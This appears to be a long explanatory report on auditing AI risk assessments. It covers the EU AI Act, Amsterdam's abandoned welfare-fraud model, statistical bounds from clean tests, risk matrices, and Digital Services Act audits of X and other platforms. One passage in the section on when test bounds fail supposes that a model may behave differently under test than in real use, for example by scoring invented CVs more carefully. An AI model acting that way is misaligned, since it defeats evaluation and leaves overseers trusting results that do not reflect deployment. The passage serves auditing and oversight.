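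Article 9 requires the provider to judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. Article 27 has no such test, so a city could describe a serious risk, list its countermeasures, notify the authority and start using the system without breaching that article. In similar cases, the city may also rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. That saves work, but a provider's assessment is unlikely to cover local conditions, such as recruiters having two minutes per application.

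The 2026 amendments made it easier to reuse a data protection assessment in a fundamental rights assessment. The earlier text required the fundamental rights assessment to complement any data protection assessment. The new wording, as reproduced in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, lets the deployer refer to the relevant parts of the data protection assessment or copy them in.

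### The unfinished standard and template

A harmonised standard for risk management would give providers a procedure to follow and a presumption that they comply with the law. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, records that the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, while the others were still in development.

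The risk management standard, prEN 18228, reached the public enquiry stage in 2026. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice of the draft from the German standards body DIN, gives the German comment period as 11 September to 11 November. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure to speed up AI standards, which allows a draft that does well in the enquiry to skip the formal vote. Comments are then held for the next version, so the standard could be published with a flaw that a commenter had correctly identified.

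The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify what level of risk is acceptable. One provider of hiring software could accept 200 wrongly low rankings a year and another only 20, and both could follow the standard. An auditor could check that each provider set its limit in advance and kept to it, but the draft does not supply the minimum specifications that Falco and colleagues wanted. A common limit would be hard to set because the same standard has to cover exam scoring, surgical robots and recruitment.

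The AI Act requires the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to write a questionnaire for deployers to use in the Article 27 assessment. In mid-2026, the *AI Impact Assessment Template* from Aona, a software vendor, described the questionnaire as still in development. Two rights organisations, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, have written an unofficial guide to the assessment. According to CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide*, the guide is meant to make the assessments a meaningful part of governance rather than a formality.

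### How frontier developers assess catastrophic risk

A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so frontier developers start their risk assessments from what the model can do. The AI Act similarly regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament briefing.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an example of such an assessment, concentrated on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Before releasing a model, OpenAI tested whether it had reached the "High" threshold, meaning that it could make existing routes to such harm significantly easier. If it had, it needed sufficient safeguards before release. A model that reached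 the "Critical" threshold, meaning that it could open up new routes to severe harm, also needed safeguards during development.

The reasoning differs from the hiring provider's because there are no past catastrophes of this kind to count. If tests show that a model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, the developer does not need to estimate how many novices would try. Once the model can help, the developer has to show that its safeguards will hold against people trying to get around them. Even a small probability of failure matters, because a single failure could kill thousands.

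These assessments would not help the hypothetical provider with the problem of career gaps, since a language model that poses no catastrophic risk can still rank applicants unfairly. In both kinds of assessment, the company sets important limits for its own product. The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models adds some outside structure by naming risks that signatories must assess, including loss of control over a model and harmful manipulation. The Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but following it does not give a presumption of compliance. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for these models.

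### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam assessed a welfare model at length, tried it on real applicants and then dropped it. The city began designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019 to flag welfare applications that might contain serious errors and needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations of applicants find no wrongdoing. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city hoped to investigate fewer people, save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection.

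The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid data such as postcodes that could stand in for them. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose predictions people can trace to individual characteristics. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, a Dutch public database of government algorithms, lists assessments of data protection, human rights and AI risks, and a plan to train staff not to trust the model too much.

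The city's data protection officer, its data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. The council's criticism led the city to use fewer variables and drop age, and Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) later described the council's input as valuable. In March 2022, however, the council had called for the project to end, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

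The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by an investigative newsroom, gives the first model's results by citizenship:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
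| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The city chose the second measure, on the grounds that it spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants. The difference was 70 per cent among people with nothing to investigate. Dutch applicants fared worse on the last measure.

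No adjustment could have made all four measures equal, because the groups had different shares of applications that merited investigation. The measures are related as follows:

share wrongly flagged = false positive rate × share with nothing to investigate

Dividing the second measure in the table by the third, the false positive rate, gives the share of applicants with nothing to investigate, about 53 per cent of Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7 per cent of the non-Dutch group, the same as the Dutch group, its false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would have been about 34 per cent, still well above the Dutch 26 per cent. The city would have met its own definition of fairness, but non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate would still have been more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants in the same position.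 The shares with nothing to investigate also depend on investigators' judgements, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

Engineers then reweighted the training data. Among applications that merited investigation, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one, and they did the opposite among applications that did not. The model had been almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality, and the reweighting nearly eliminated this difference. But Lighthouse Reports found that the model's bias against full-time parents grew, and the city had not checked for bias by parenthood.

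In the 2023 pilot, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. It led to more investigations instead of fewer and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. It was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, the reverse of the first model's pattern. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases merited investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. Raising the threshold could have fixed that, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

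Sources disagree about how the pilot was designed. The Pulitzer Center article describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier results, not with their decisions on the same applicants. The newsroom's own figures also have a weakness, because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. City staff ran the newsroom's tests instead, and the tests did not fully reproduce some of the city's earlier results.

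Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024. The city estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, but cautioned that this was a rough figure because existing staff had done much of the work. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more accurate than staff.

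People involved disagree about what the case shows. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought no refinement could help, because officials should not use data on past behaviour to judge what people will do. He had also warned that reweighting by nationality could leave smaller groups, such as migrant women, with a bias that is hard to detect.

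Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping the model also meant choosing to rely on the caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found that the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process was discriminatory but did not see that as a reason to add an algorithm.

The pilot is good evidence for running a trial with criteria fixed in advance, since earlier tests had suggested that the model was fair and about 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. It is weaker evidence about whether a better model could have worked, and it could not settle the Participation Council's objection that the city should not investigate people this way when so few commit fraud. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several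 times.

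## How an auditor tests a risk assessment

A risk assessment is a prediction, so an auditor cannot check it against outcomes before deployment. Later outcomes may not settle whether it was right either, since a fault that a provider rated at a 1 per cent chance can occur even if the estimate was correct. The auditor therefore checks whether the provider followed the required procedure, whether the evidence supports its estimates, and whether the assessment leaves out anything important. Each check needs its own test, because a provider can pass one and fail the others. The provider of the hypothetical hiring tool could complete every step on time, yet take its figures from a test of twenty applications and never consider people who write in a second language.

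### Checking the procedure

An auditor can settle most questions about procedure by checking dated records. For the career-gap entry in the invented provider's register, the file history should show that someone set the 3-point limit before the test found a 2-point difference, and the test record should name the release that the provider plans to sell. The auditor should also talk to the people listed as owners of each risk, since some of them may not know they are listed.

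Copied text in a risk assessment is a warning sign. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,181 model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside models on Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks or limitations, and 96 per cent of those sections were exact duplicates of others. About 85 per cent contained no substantive information on risk, mostly because the developer had left the default template in place. Some copying is reasonable, since many of the models are variants of an earlier one, and a model card is much less formal than the assessment that EU law requires. But an auditor can easily compare an assessment with published templates and with the provider's earlier versions. If the underlying language model has changed since the last release but the text hasn't, the provider probably did not reassess anything.

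### Tracing a rating to its evidence

An auditor should be able to trace every rating to a measurement or to a named person's judgement. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, sets out a chain of steps that an auditor can follow backwards. A risk analysis produces objectives, criteria are used to judge whether the developer has met them, the developer documents its measures, and the result is assessed overall. For career gaps, the auditor would start from the decision to accept the risk, find the 3-point limit, and ask for the test that produced the 2-point figure. The auditor would also ask which applications the provider used and how it decided who was qualified.

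That test may be much weaker evidence than the register suggests. Suppose the provider used 500 qualified applicants with a career gap and 500 without, and 18 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second reached the top tenth. With groups this small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 points in favour of people with gaps to 7 points against them. The estimate in the register is that 200 people a year will miss the top tenth because of a gap, but the test result is also consistent with 700. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the difference is below 3 points, the provider would need about 8,300 applicants in each group, assuming the measured difference was still 2 points.

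The auditor should also check the claimed effect of each protective measure. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, recommends running otherwise identical tests with the measure on and off. A cautious comparison uses the highest plausible rate of harm with the measure on and the lowest plausible rate with it off. For the hiring tool, the provider would score the same applications with employment dates visible and with them hidden.

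Two measures against the same hazard can miss the same cases, just as two AI auditors can. If a second recruiter reviewed the foreign licences that the first had rejected, both might misread the same documents, and all 15 people wrongly rejected each year would still be rejected. *R-BED* notes that, without evidence that two measures fail independently, the chance that both fail can be as high as the lower of their two failure rates.

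### What a clean test result shows

Providers may support a low rating with a test that found no failures. Such a result limits how high the failure rate can be, but does not show that it is zero. If a system fails in a share *p* of cases, the probability of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

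The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the true failure rate were higher than the bound, more than 95 per cent of such tests would have produced at least one failure. The exact formula requires 29 trials without a failure to bring the bound below 10 per cent, 299 for 1 per cent and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent.

Suppose the hiring tool's provider runs 3,000 typical applications through the tool and finds that it misreads none of them. The upper bound on the error rate is then 0.1 per cent, which would mean 200 errors a year among 200,000 applications. The test cannot show whether the true number is 200 or zero.

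The guarantee is weaker for smaller groups. Qualified people with career gaps make up 10,000 of the 200,000 applicants, so a representative sample of 3,000 would include about 150 of them. For this group the bound is 2 per cent, or 200 people a year, so all 200 possible errors could still fall on people with career gaps despite the clean result. An auditor concerned about a particular group should ask for a separate, larger sample of that group.

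A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or roughly 320 errors a year in this example. After fixing the fault, engineers need to test the tool on new applications. Passing the same 3,000 again would add little evidence, because they have adjusted the tool to pass those cases.

Public safety tests for language models are often too small to rule out rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviewed eight sets of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, the largest with 2,100. A model that answered harmfully once in a thousand prompts would have a 73 per cent chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts. Seven of the eight sets were large enough for a perfect score to bring the upper bound on a model's rate of harmful answers down to 1 per cent. The paper recommends that laboratories publish this bound next to the score, since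 they already have the data to calculate it.

The number of clean trials needed depends on the acceptable failure rate. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) treats that rate as a value judgement that a public authority should make before testing, and compares it to aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. For example, if a regulator allowed the hiring tool 20 errors a year, the provider would need about 30,000 clean trials. Since EU law leaves the acceptable rate largely to providers, the auditor can check only whether the number of trials was calculated correctly from that rate.

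### When the bound does not hold

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testers often break the first assumption by generating many cases from a few templates. If 3,000 test CVs come from 100 templates, and all the variants of a template pass or fail together, the provider has in effect run only 100 trials. The bound on the error rate is then 3 per cent, or 6,000 errors a year.

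Test cases can also differ from the applications the tool will process in use. Old applications from large employers include few of the scanned, badly formatted or translated CVs that a small employer might receive. The auditor should compare the test set with recent real applications by occupation, language, file format and length of career. Deliberately difficult cases are useful for finding faults, but the failure rate among them is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

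A more awkward problem is that a model may behave differently under test. Invented CVs may contain telltale signs, such as employers that do not exist, and a model could respond to those signs by scoring the CVs more carefully than real ones. In that case 3,000 clean trials would show only how the model behaves in tests, and running 30,000 would not help. Auditors can mix test applications with real ones and remove the test ones before a recruiter acts. They can also have people check a random sample of real rankings, though this is slower.

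Brundage and colleagues warn that updates can make a result misleading within days or weeks. A new language model would require 3,000 new trials. The provider could skip them for a change such as a button's colour, but should have to explain why the change could not affect the rankings.

### Rating hazards a second time

Many ratings rest on judgement because nobody can measure the harm in advance. An auditor can test these ratings by asking other experts to rate a sample of the hazards without seeing the provider's scores. The sample should include hazards that the provider rated low, since those are the ones it decided not to act on. However, studies suggest that competent assessors often disagree even when nobody has made a mistake.

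*Farsight* (2024) presents a tool that helps developers think of possible harms. To evaluate it, 42 people at Google listed 895 distinct harms that four AI features might cause, such as a summary that omits a crucial part of an email. Seven researchers with experience in responsible AI then rated the harms for likelihood and severity on four-point scales, with three researchers rating each harm. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A figure in the same paper gives 0.11 and 0.10. One of the harms was that a human resources department might use a toxicity filter to screen job applicants and unfairly reject some. Its three severity ratings were 1, 3 and 4.

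Kappa can make agreement look worse than it is when most ratings fall into one or two categories, as they do in many of the paper's published examples. The raters were also not specialists in the fields concerned, such as education. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested three certified psychiatrists, who spent 90 minutes practising with a shared rating guide and then rated 360 answers that language models had given to invented messages about mental health. The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the answers. Anything below 0.40 counts as poor, and the psychiatrists scored 0.16 for the likelihood of harm and 0.19 for its severity. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the figures only to 0.37 and 0.41.

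Interviews suggested that more training would not have resolved the three psychiatrists' disagreement. One looked first for anything that could directly hurt someone, another worried that a cold but safe answer would stop a person from seeking help, and the third gave most weight to cultural context. They disagreed more about answers on suicide, where the stakes were higher, than about answers on attention deficit disorder.

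People agree more about facts that are already on record. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers coded what developers' reports and later evaluations covered. Krippendorff's alpha, another scale on which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.75 for the developers' reports and 0.83 for the later evaluations. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two people coded incidents in which AI had harmed children or might have. Alpha on a sample of 150 was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the kind of failure behind it. Kappa was 0.58 for whether to flag an incident as a plausible worst case. The statistics are not strictly comparable, but the pattern suggests that an auditor's findings about what an assessment contains will be more repeatable than a second opinion on its ratings.

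Even after discussion, experts disagree a lot about middling risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 types of AI risk over three rounds, in which they could read each other's reasons and change their answers. One task was to rate how vulnerable different groups were to each risk, from 1 to 5. The study counted a consensus when 90 per cent of the ratings lay within one point of the median. Experts reached consensus in 81 per cent of cases with a median of 5, but in only 14 per cent of those rated "moderately vulnerable", even though the rule is easier to satisfy in the middle of the scale, where three ratings lie within one point of the median instead of two. The experts were making broad judgements about society rather than assessing one product, but many decisions to accept or reduce a risk also concern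 middling hazards.

A different second rating is therefore weak evidence that the provider was wrong. It matters more whether the difference would change a decision. Suppose the auditor's experts rate 20 of the invented tool's hazards and score six of them higher than the provider did. The provider's existing measures would be adequate for four of the six at either rating. The other two would need a new measure at the higher rating, so the auditor should ask the provider to justify those two scores or collect better evidence.

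### The trouble with risk matrices

A risk matrix adds errors of its own. Assessors rate likelihood and severity on short scales, often multiply the two numbers, and rank hazards by the result. The following example uses invented figures and three levels for each scale. A likelihood of harm below 1 per cent is level 1, one between 1 and 10 per cent is level 2, and anything higher is level 3. Severity is measured in lost pay, with boundaries between levels at €1,000 and €10,000.

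| Hazard | Chance per applicant | Lost pay | Matrix score | Expected loss per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool drops a past job from a CV | 0.9% (level 1) | €9,000 (level 2) | 2 | €81 |
| An interview invitation goes out late | 1.1% (level 2) | €1,100 (level 2) | 4 | €12 |
| The model undervalues a foreign degree | 9% (level 2) | €9,000 (level 2) | 4 | €810 |

The late invitation scores twice as high as the dropped job, although its expected loss is less than a sixth as large. It also gets the same score as the undervalued degree, which causes applicants 67 times as much loss. Matrices are least accurate when more likely harms are milder, as with the late invitation and the dropped job. In a register of such pairs, the matrix would rank every pair in the wrong order, while tossing a coin would rank about half of them correctly.

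Multiplying levels also treats them as measurements, when they only give an order. *AI Harmonics* (2025) points out that people may agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss and financial loss worse than inconvenience, but not on how much worse. The choice of numbers can therefore change the ranking. If the severity levels are numbered 1, 2 and 3, a hazard with likelihood 3 and severity 1 scores 3, while one with likelihood 1 and severity 2 scores 2. If the levels are numbered 1, 4 and 9 instead, their order is the same, but the second hazard scores 4 and ranks above the first.

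Assessors may not judge likelihood and severity separately. The psychiatrists' ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.91, which Jafari and colleagues read as a sign that the psychiatrists relied on one overall impression of risk. If so, multiplying the two ratings counts that impression twice.

A matrix can still be a convenient way to display results, and it usually separates the worst hazards from the trivial ones. The auditor should ask for the estimates behind the levels and recalculate the ranking with the highest and lowest values each level allows. If the order changes, the provider should not use the matrix to decide which hazard to deal with first. Expected loss has limits too, because it can be small even for a hazard that could, in rare cases, kill someone. *R-BED* rules out accepting a prohibited or irreversible harm just because its expected value is small.

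### Looking for what is missing

Testing the ratings will not reveal hazards missing from the provider's list. To look for these, the auditor can draw up a separate list before reading the provider's and then compare the two. The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both have missed. Suppose the provider lists 40 hazards and the auditor 30, with 20 on both lists. The auditor has found half of the hazards on the provider's list. If the auditor's 30 are also half of all hazards, the total is 60. The two lists together cover 50, so 10 are on neither. The real number will be higher if the auditor and the provider tend to overlook the same things.

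Incident databases add harms that neither may have imagined. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, while a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The OECD uses language models to sort news reports and sometimes counts one incident several times. According to the paper, such counts are still a reasonable minimum for most harms because so many go unreported. Harms from hiring tools are probably especially underreported, since rejected applicants seldom learn that software ranked them, let alone why. An auditor should not treat a lack of recorded incidents as evidence that a hazard is rare.

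Comparisons with these databases have found large omissions. Rao and colleagues found that in January 2025, malicious use such as fraud accounted for 22 per cent of the harms in the AI Incident Database but only 4 per cent of the risks that developers named in model cards. The two shares need not match, because journalists report some harms more than others, but a gap this wide suggests that developers think more about a model's errors than about how people might misuse it.

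Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, ran a stricter test on the risk disclosures that American securities law requires. Using a list of 24 risk types, they matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings the companies involved made before and after each one. In half of the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. The filings covered the risk type in 67 per cent of incidents where a system failed or came under attack, but in only 2 per cent of those that harmed society more broadly, for example by damaging the news media. Even when disclosure of any AI harm counted as a match, 26 per cent of the incidents had none. Companies have to report only what would matter to an investor, so some may have considered these risks internally without disclosing them. An auditor can run the same comparison on a company's internal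 risk register, which is not limited to risks that matter to investors.

An auditor can also use the databases to decide where to look. Among the 1,331 incidents that Jiao and colleagues studied, harm to children occurred more often alongside misuse, weak governance or a poor fit with the setting than alongside defects in the model, though they call this finding provisional. In one case, a weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. Nobody had to confirm the alert before armed police responded. An assessment of the model alone might have listed false alarms as a minor risk.

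Affected people may know about harms that the news hasn't covered and the provider hasn't heard about. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger et al., 2025) explains that the EU's rules for platform audits cover how information sources were chosen and whether anyone tested the assumptions with the groups concerned. For the hiring tool, the auditor could interview parents returning to work, disabled applicants and staff at job centres, and then check whether the register includes each problem they raise. The choice of groups matters. Amsterdam's checks of its welfare model, for example, had left out parents.

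### The case for a flawed assessment

Defenders of risk assessments can argue that they are worth auditing despite such poor agreement and so many omissions, because even a poor assessment makes a company write down its assumptions and name someone responsible for each risk. If the invented provider writes that 200 people a year will miss the top tenth and the log later shows 700, the provider cannot claim that it never considered career gaps, and the manager named in the register has to explain the difference.

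There is some evidence that disclosure changes behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. AI companies also reduced the gaps between groups in their systems' error rates after an independent audit published them. In both examples, however, the public saw measured results, not forecasts. An internal risk register that only the auditor reads would not create the same pressure.

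Written warnings have a less encouraging record. Only 5 per cent of the 1,901 incidents led a company to disclose a type of risk it had not disclosed before, and only 1 per cent led to a revision that dealt with the incident itself. After American regulators issued guidance on cybersecurity disclosures in 2011, companies began to list such risks whether or not they were particularly exposed, and the warnings became less useful for predicting breaches. A company that lists every risk tells readers very little, but it may be safer legally because nobody can accuse it of leaving one out.

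The defence therefore works best for assessments that are specific enough to be proved wrong. An auditor can support it by reporting separately on procedure, evidence and omissions. The auditor might then judge the hypothetical provider favourably for completing its register on time, but unfavourably for accepting the career-gap risk based on 1,000 applications.

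## What outside audits of risk assessments found under the EU Digital Services Act

More than 40 audits published under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online services, examine how a company assessed its own risks. The audited companies run the largest platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). The invented hiring tool is far too small to fall under these rules, but its auditor would face many of the same problems.

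### The duties and their link to AI

Article 34 requires these companies to assess "systemic risks" once a year. These risks can come from a service's design, operation or use, and include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health, fundamental rights and children. The companies must consider how their recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data contribute to the risks, and must keep the supporting documents for at least three years. They must also carry out an assessment before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks. Only this last assessment is strictly ex ante, since the yearly one covers a service already in use.

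Under Article 35, the company must reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. Article 37 requires it to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. Holznagel explains in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that the company must give the auditor access to all relevant data, and that the auditor must recommend specific changes if the opinion is not positive. The company publishes the audit and a reply stating which recommendations it will follow.

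These audits matter for AI because recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos each person sees, are AI systems that learn from users' behaviour. The duties will soon apply to ChatGPT too. The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that the chatbot counts as a very large search engine and has until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

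ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act is based on its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many ChatGPT conversations involve no web search, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, consider whether the risk assessment must cover those as well. Article 34 extends to a service's "related systems", and they think there is a case for counting the chat function as one. If the Commission disagrees, an audit might cover how ChatGPT picks news sources but leave out other conversations, such as those with lonely teenagers.

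### The first 19 audits

The first audits came out in late 2024 and covered 19 services. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG audited 17 of them. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reviewed all 19 audits and found that the auditors had mostly checked procedure, such as whether a platform had documented its process and linked each risk to a measure. Most conclusions on Articles 34 and 35 were positive or positive with comments, and only X received negative ones. AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received disclaimers of opinion because the Commission was investigating them.

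EY's audit of YouTube is a typical check of procedure. EY inspected the criteria and thresholds that YouTube used to score each risk, but Holznagel found no sign that EY had questioned them or formed its own view of the risks. An auditor who checked the hypothetical hiring tool this way would confirm that the provider had met its own limit for career gaps, without asking whether the provider's test was large enough to show that.

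At least three audits, of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, recommended clearer policies on when a new function needs its own risk assessment, but none of the three identified a function that the platform should have assessed before launch. To do so, the auditor would have had to decide what counts as a "critical impact", and Albert notes that Articles 34 and 35 came with no settled benchmarks.

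Some auditors had also agreed in advance not to interpret unclear parts of the law. EY's contract with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, excluded opinions on legal interpretation, and EY left it to Meta to define ambiguous terms. Holznagel objects that the auditor then tests a company against the company's own reading of the law. If auditors interpreted the law themselves, they would sometimes disagree, as lower courts do, but Holznagel sees this as an advantage because it would help a shared understanding develop. However, a company's result would then depend partly on which auditor it hired.

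EY gave no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems" at YouTube. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements. EY explained that algorithms can reproduce their programmers' biases and may not work as intended. Holznagel points out that this is a reason to test them. The Commission's audit rules require such tests only where the auditor has "reasonable doubts". Researchers and journalists had already published so much about recommender systems that it seems unlikely an auditor had no such doubts.

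### X, FTI and BDO

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was much more critical in its *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024). FTI audited X's duties on systemic risks even though the Commission had been investigating X's handling of those risks since December 2023.

X's risk assessment mentioned the factors listed in Article 34, but FTI saw no evidence that X had examined them robustly and effectively. FTI recommended that X fully assess each recommender system and also assess its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves some borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X had treated the policy only as a protective measure, although leaving the posts up can also create a risk. According to Albert, X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data but never gave it to the auditor.

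FTI's other negative conclusion was about mitigation. X judged its protective measures by the amount of prohibited content that its systems missed and users reported. That amount would fall if users stopped reporting, even if X's systems had not improved. FTI found no other metric for effectiveness and concluded that X could not confirm that its protective measures were reducing risk as expected. FTI also could not verify that X had changed its algorithms in response to the risks it had identified.

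FTI's audit also had faults. It rated X's yearly assessment "positive with comments", although the comment was that X had missed the deadline and so had not complied. In its summary, FTI states that X does not preserve the documents behind its risk assessments, but in its detailed findings it says only that it could not verify whether X preserves them.

FTI also concluded that X's public archive of advertisements contained the required information. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, in part for that archive, which lacked essential data and was hard to access, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). FTI, the strictest of the first auditors, had missed or excused this breach. The European Commission (2026) responded in its decision to a claim based on the independent audit's favourable conclusions, but still imposed the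 fine.

A month after the audit, X replied in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024). It had made some small repairs, such as fixing a faulty link to a contact form, but refused to act on either of the negative conclusions about systemic risk. In both cases, X said it would wait for the Commission's decision because the Commission was investigating these duties, their meaning was uncertain, and the Commission might contradict the auditor. The uncertainty was real, but X could have started measuring whether its controls worked without knowing how the Commission would interpret the law.

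X then replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry body that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group had advised auditors that in many cases they should not reach a conclusion on a duty the Commission was investigating. Of the 19 services in the first round, only X and AliExpress changed auditors for the second. Albert regards X's choice as conspicuous because X could expect BDO to withhold its opinion. Albert also acknowledges that the DSA lets companies change auditors and that some other EU rules require them to do so to protect auditors' independence. The change gave X a more lenient auditor, but it doesn't prove that X switched for that reason.

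BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers 75 duties. BDO reached no conclusion on the ten under investigation and a positive conclusion, with or without comments, on 51. For the other 14, nothing had happened during the year that would put X's procedures to the test, so BDO checked only how X had designed them. The two audits compare as follows on systemic risk:

| Duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 |
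|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks every year, Article 34(1) | Positive with comments | No conclusion |
| Consider recommender systems and other factors, Article 34(2) | Negative | No conclusion |
| Keep supporting documents, Article 34(3) | No conclusion | Positive, with or without comments |
| Reduce the risks, Article 35(1) | Negative | No conclusion |

BDO's overall opinion was still negative, even though that requires at least one negative conclusion and BDO had none. BDO stated that, without the ten investigated duties, the result would have been "positive with comments". It called its opinion "'Negative' (Qualified)" because it lacked evidence, but a lack of evidence would not justify an adverse opinion in a financial audit. Anyone who looked only at the overall results would see that X had failed twice, but not that the second auditor had found no breach because it had not examined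 the duties in dispute.

### Should auditors stay silent during an investigation?

The auditors argue that the Commission may hold evidence they have not seen. EY wrote in its Facebook audit that the investigations might produce "potentially significant contrary evidence", so it could not be sure that its own evidence was sufficient. BDO said it did not know the criteria behind the Commission's proceedings and so could not design suitable tests. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

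Holznagel doubts that auditors can lawfully skip auditing a duty because it is under investigation, since nothing in Article 37 explicitly allows it. Confidentiality is no reason to skip the audit, because a company can remove sensitive information from the published report. An auditor might have an excuse if the company refused to cooperate, but EY stated that Facebook had cooperated fully. None of the auditors argued that an audit would force a company to incriminate itself, and companies have only limited protection against self-incrimination.

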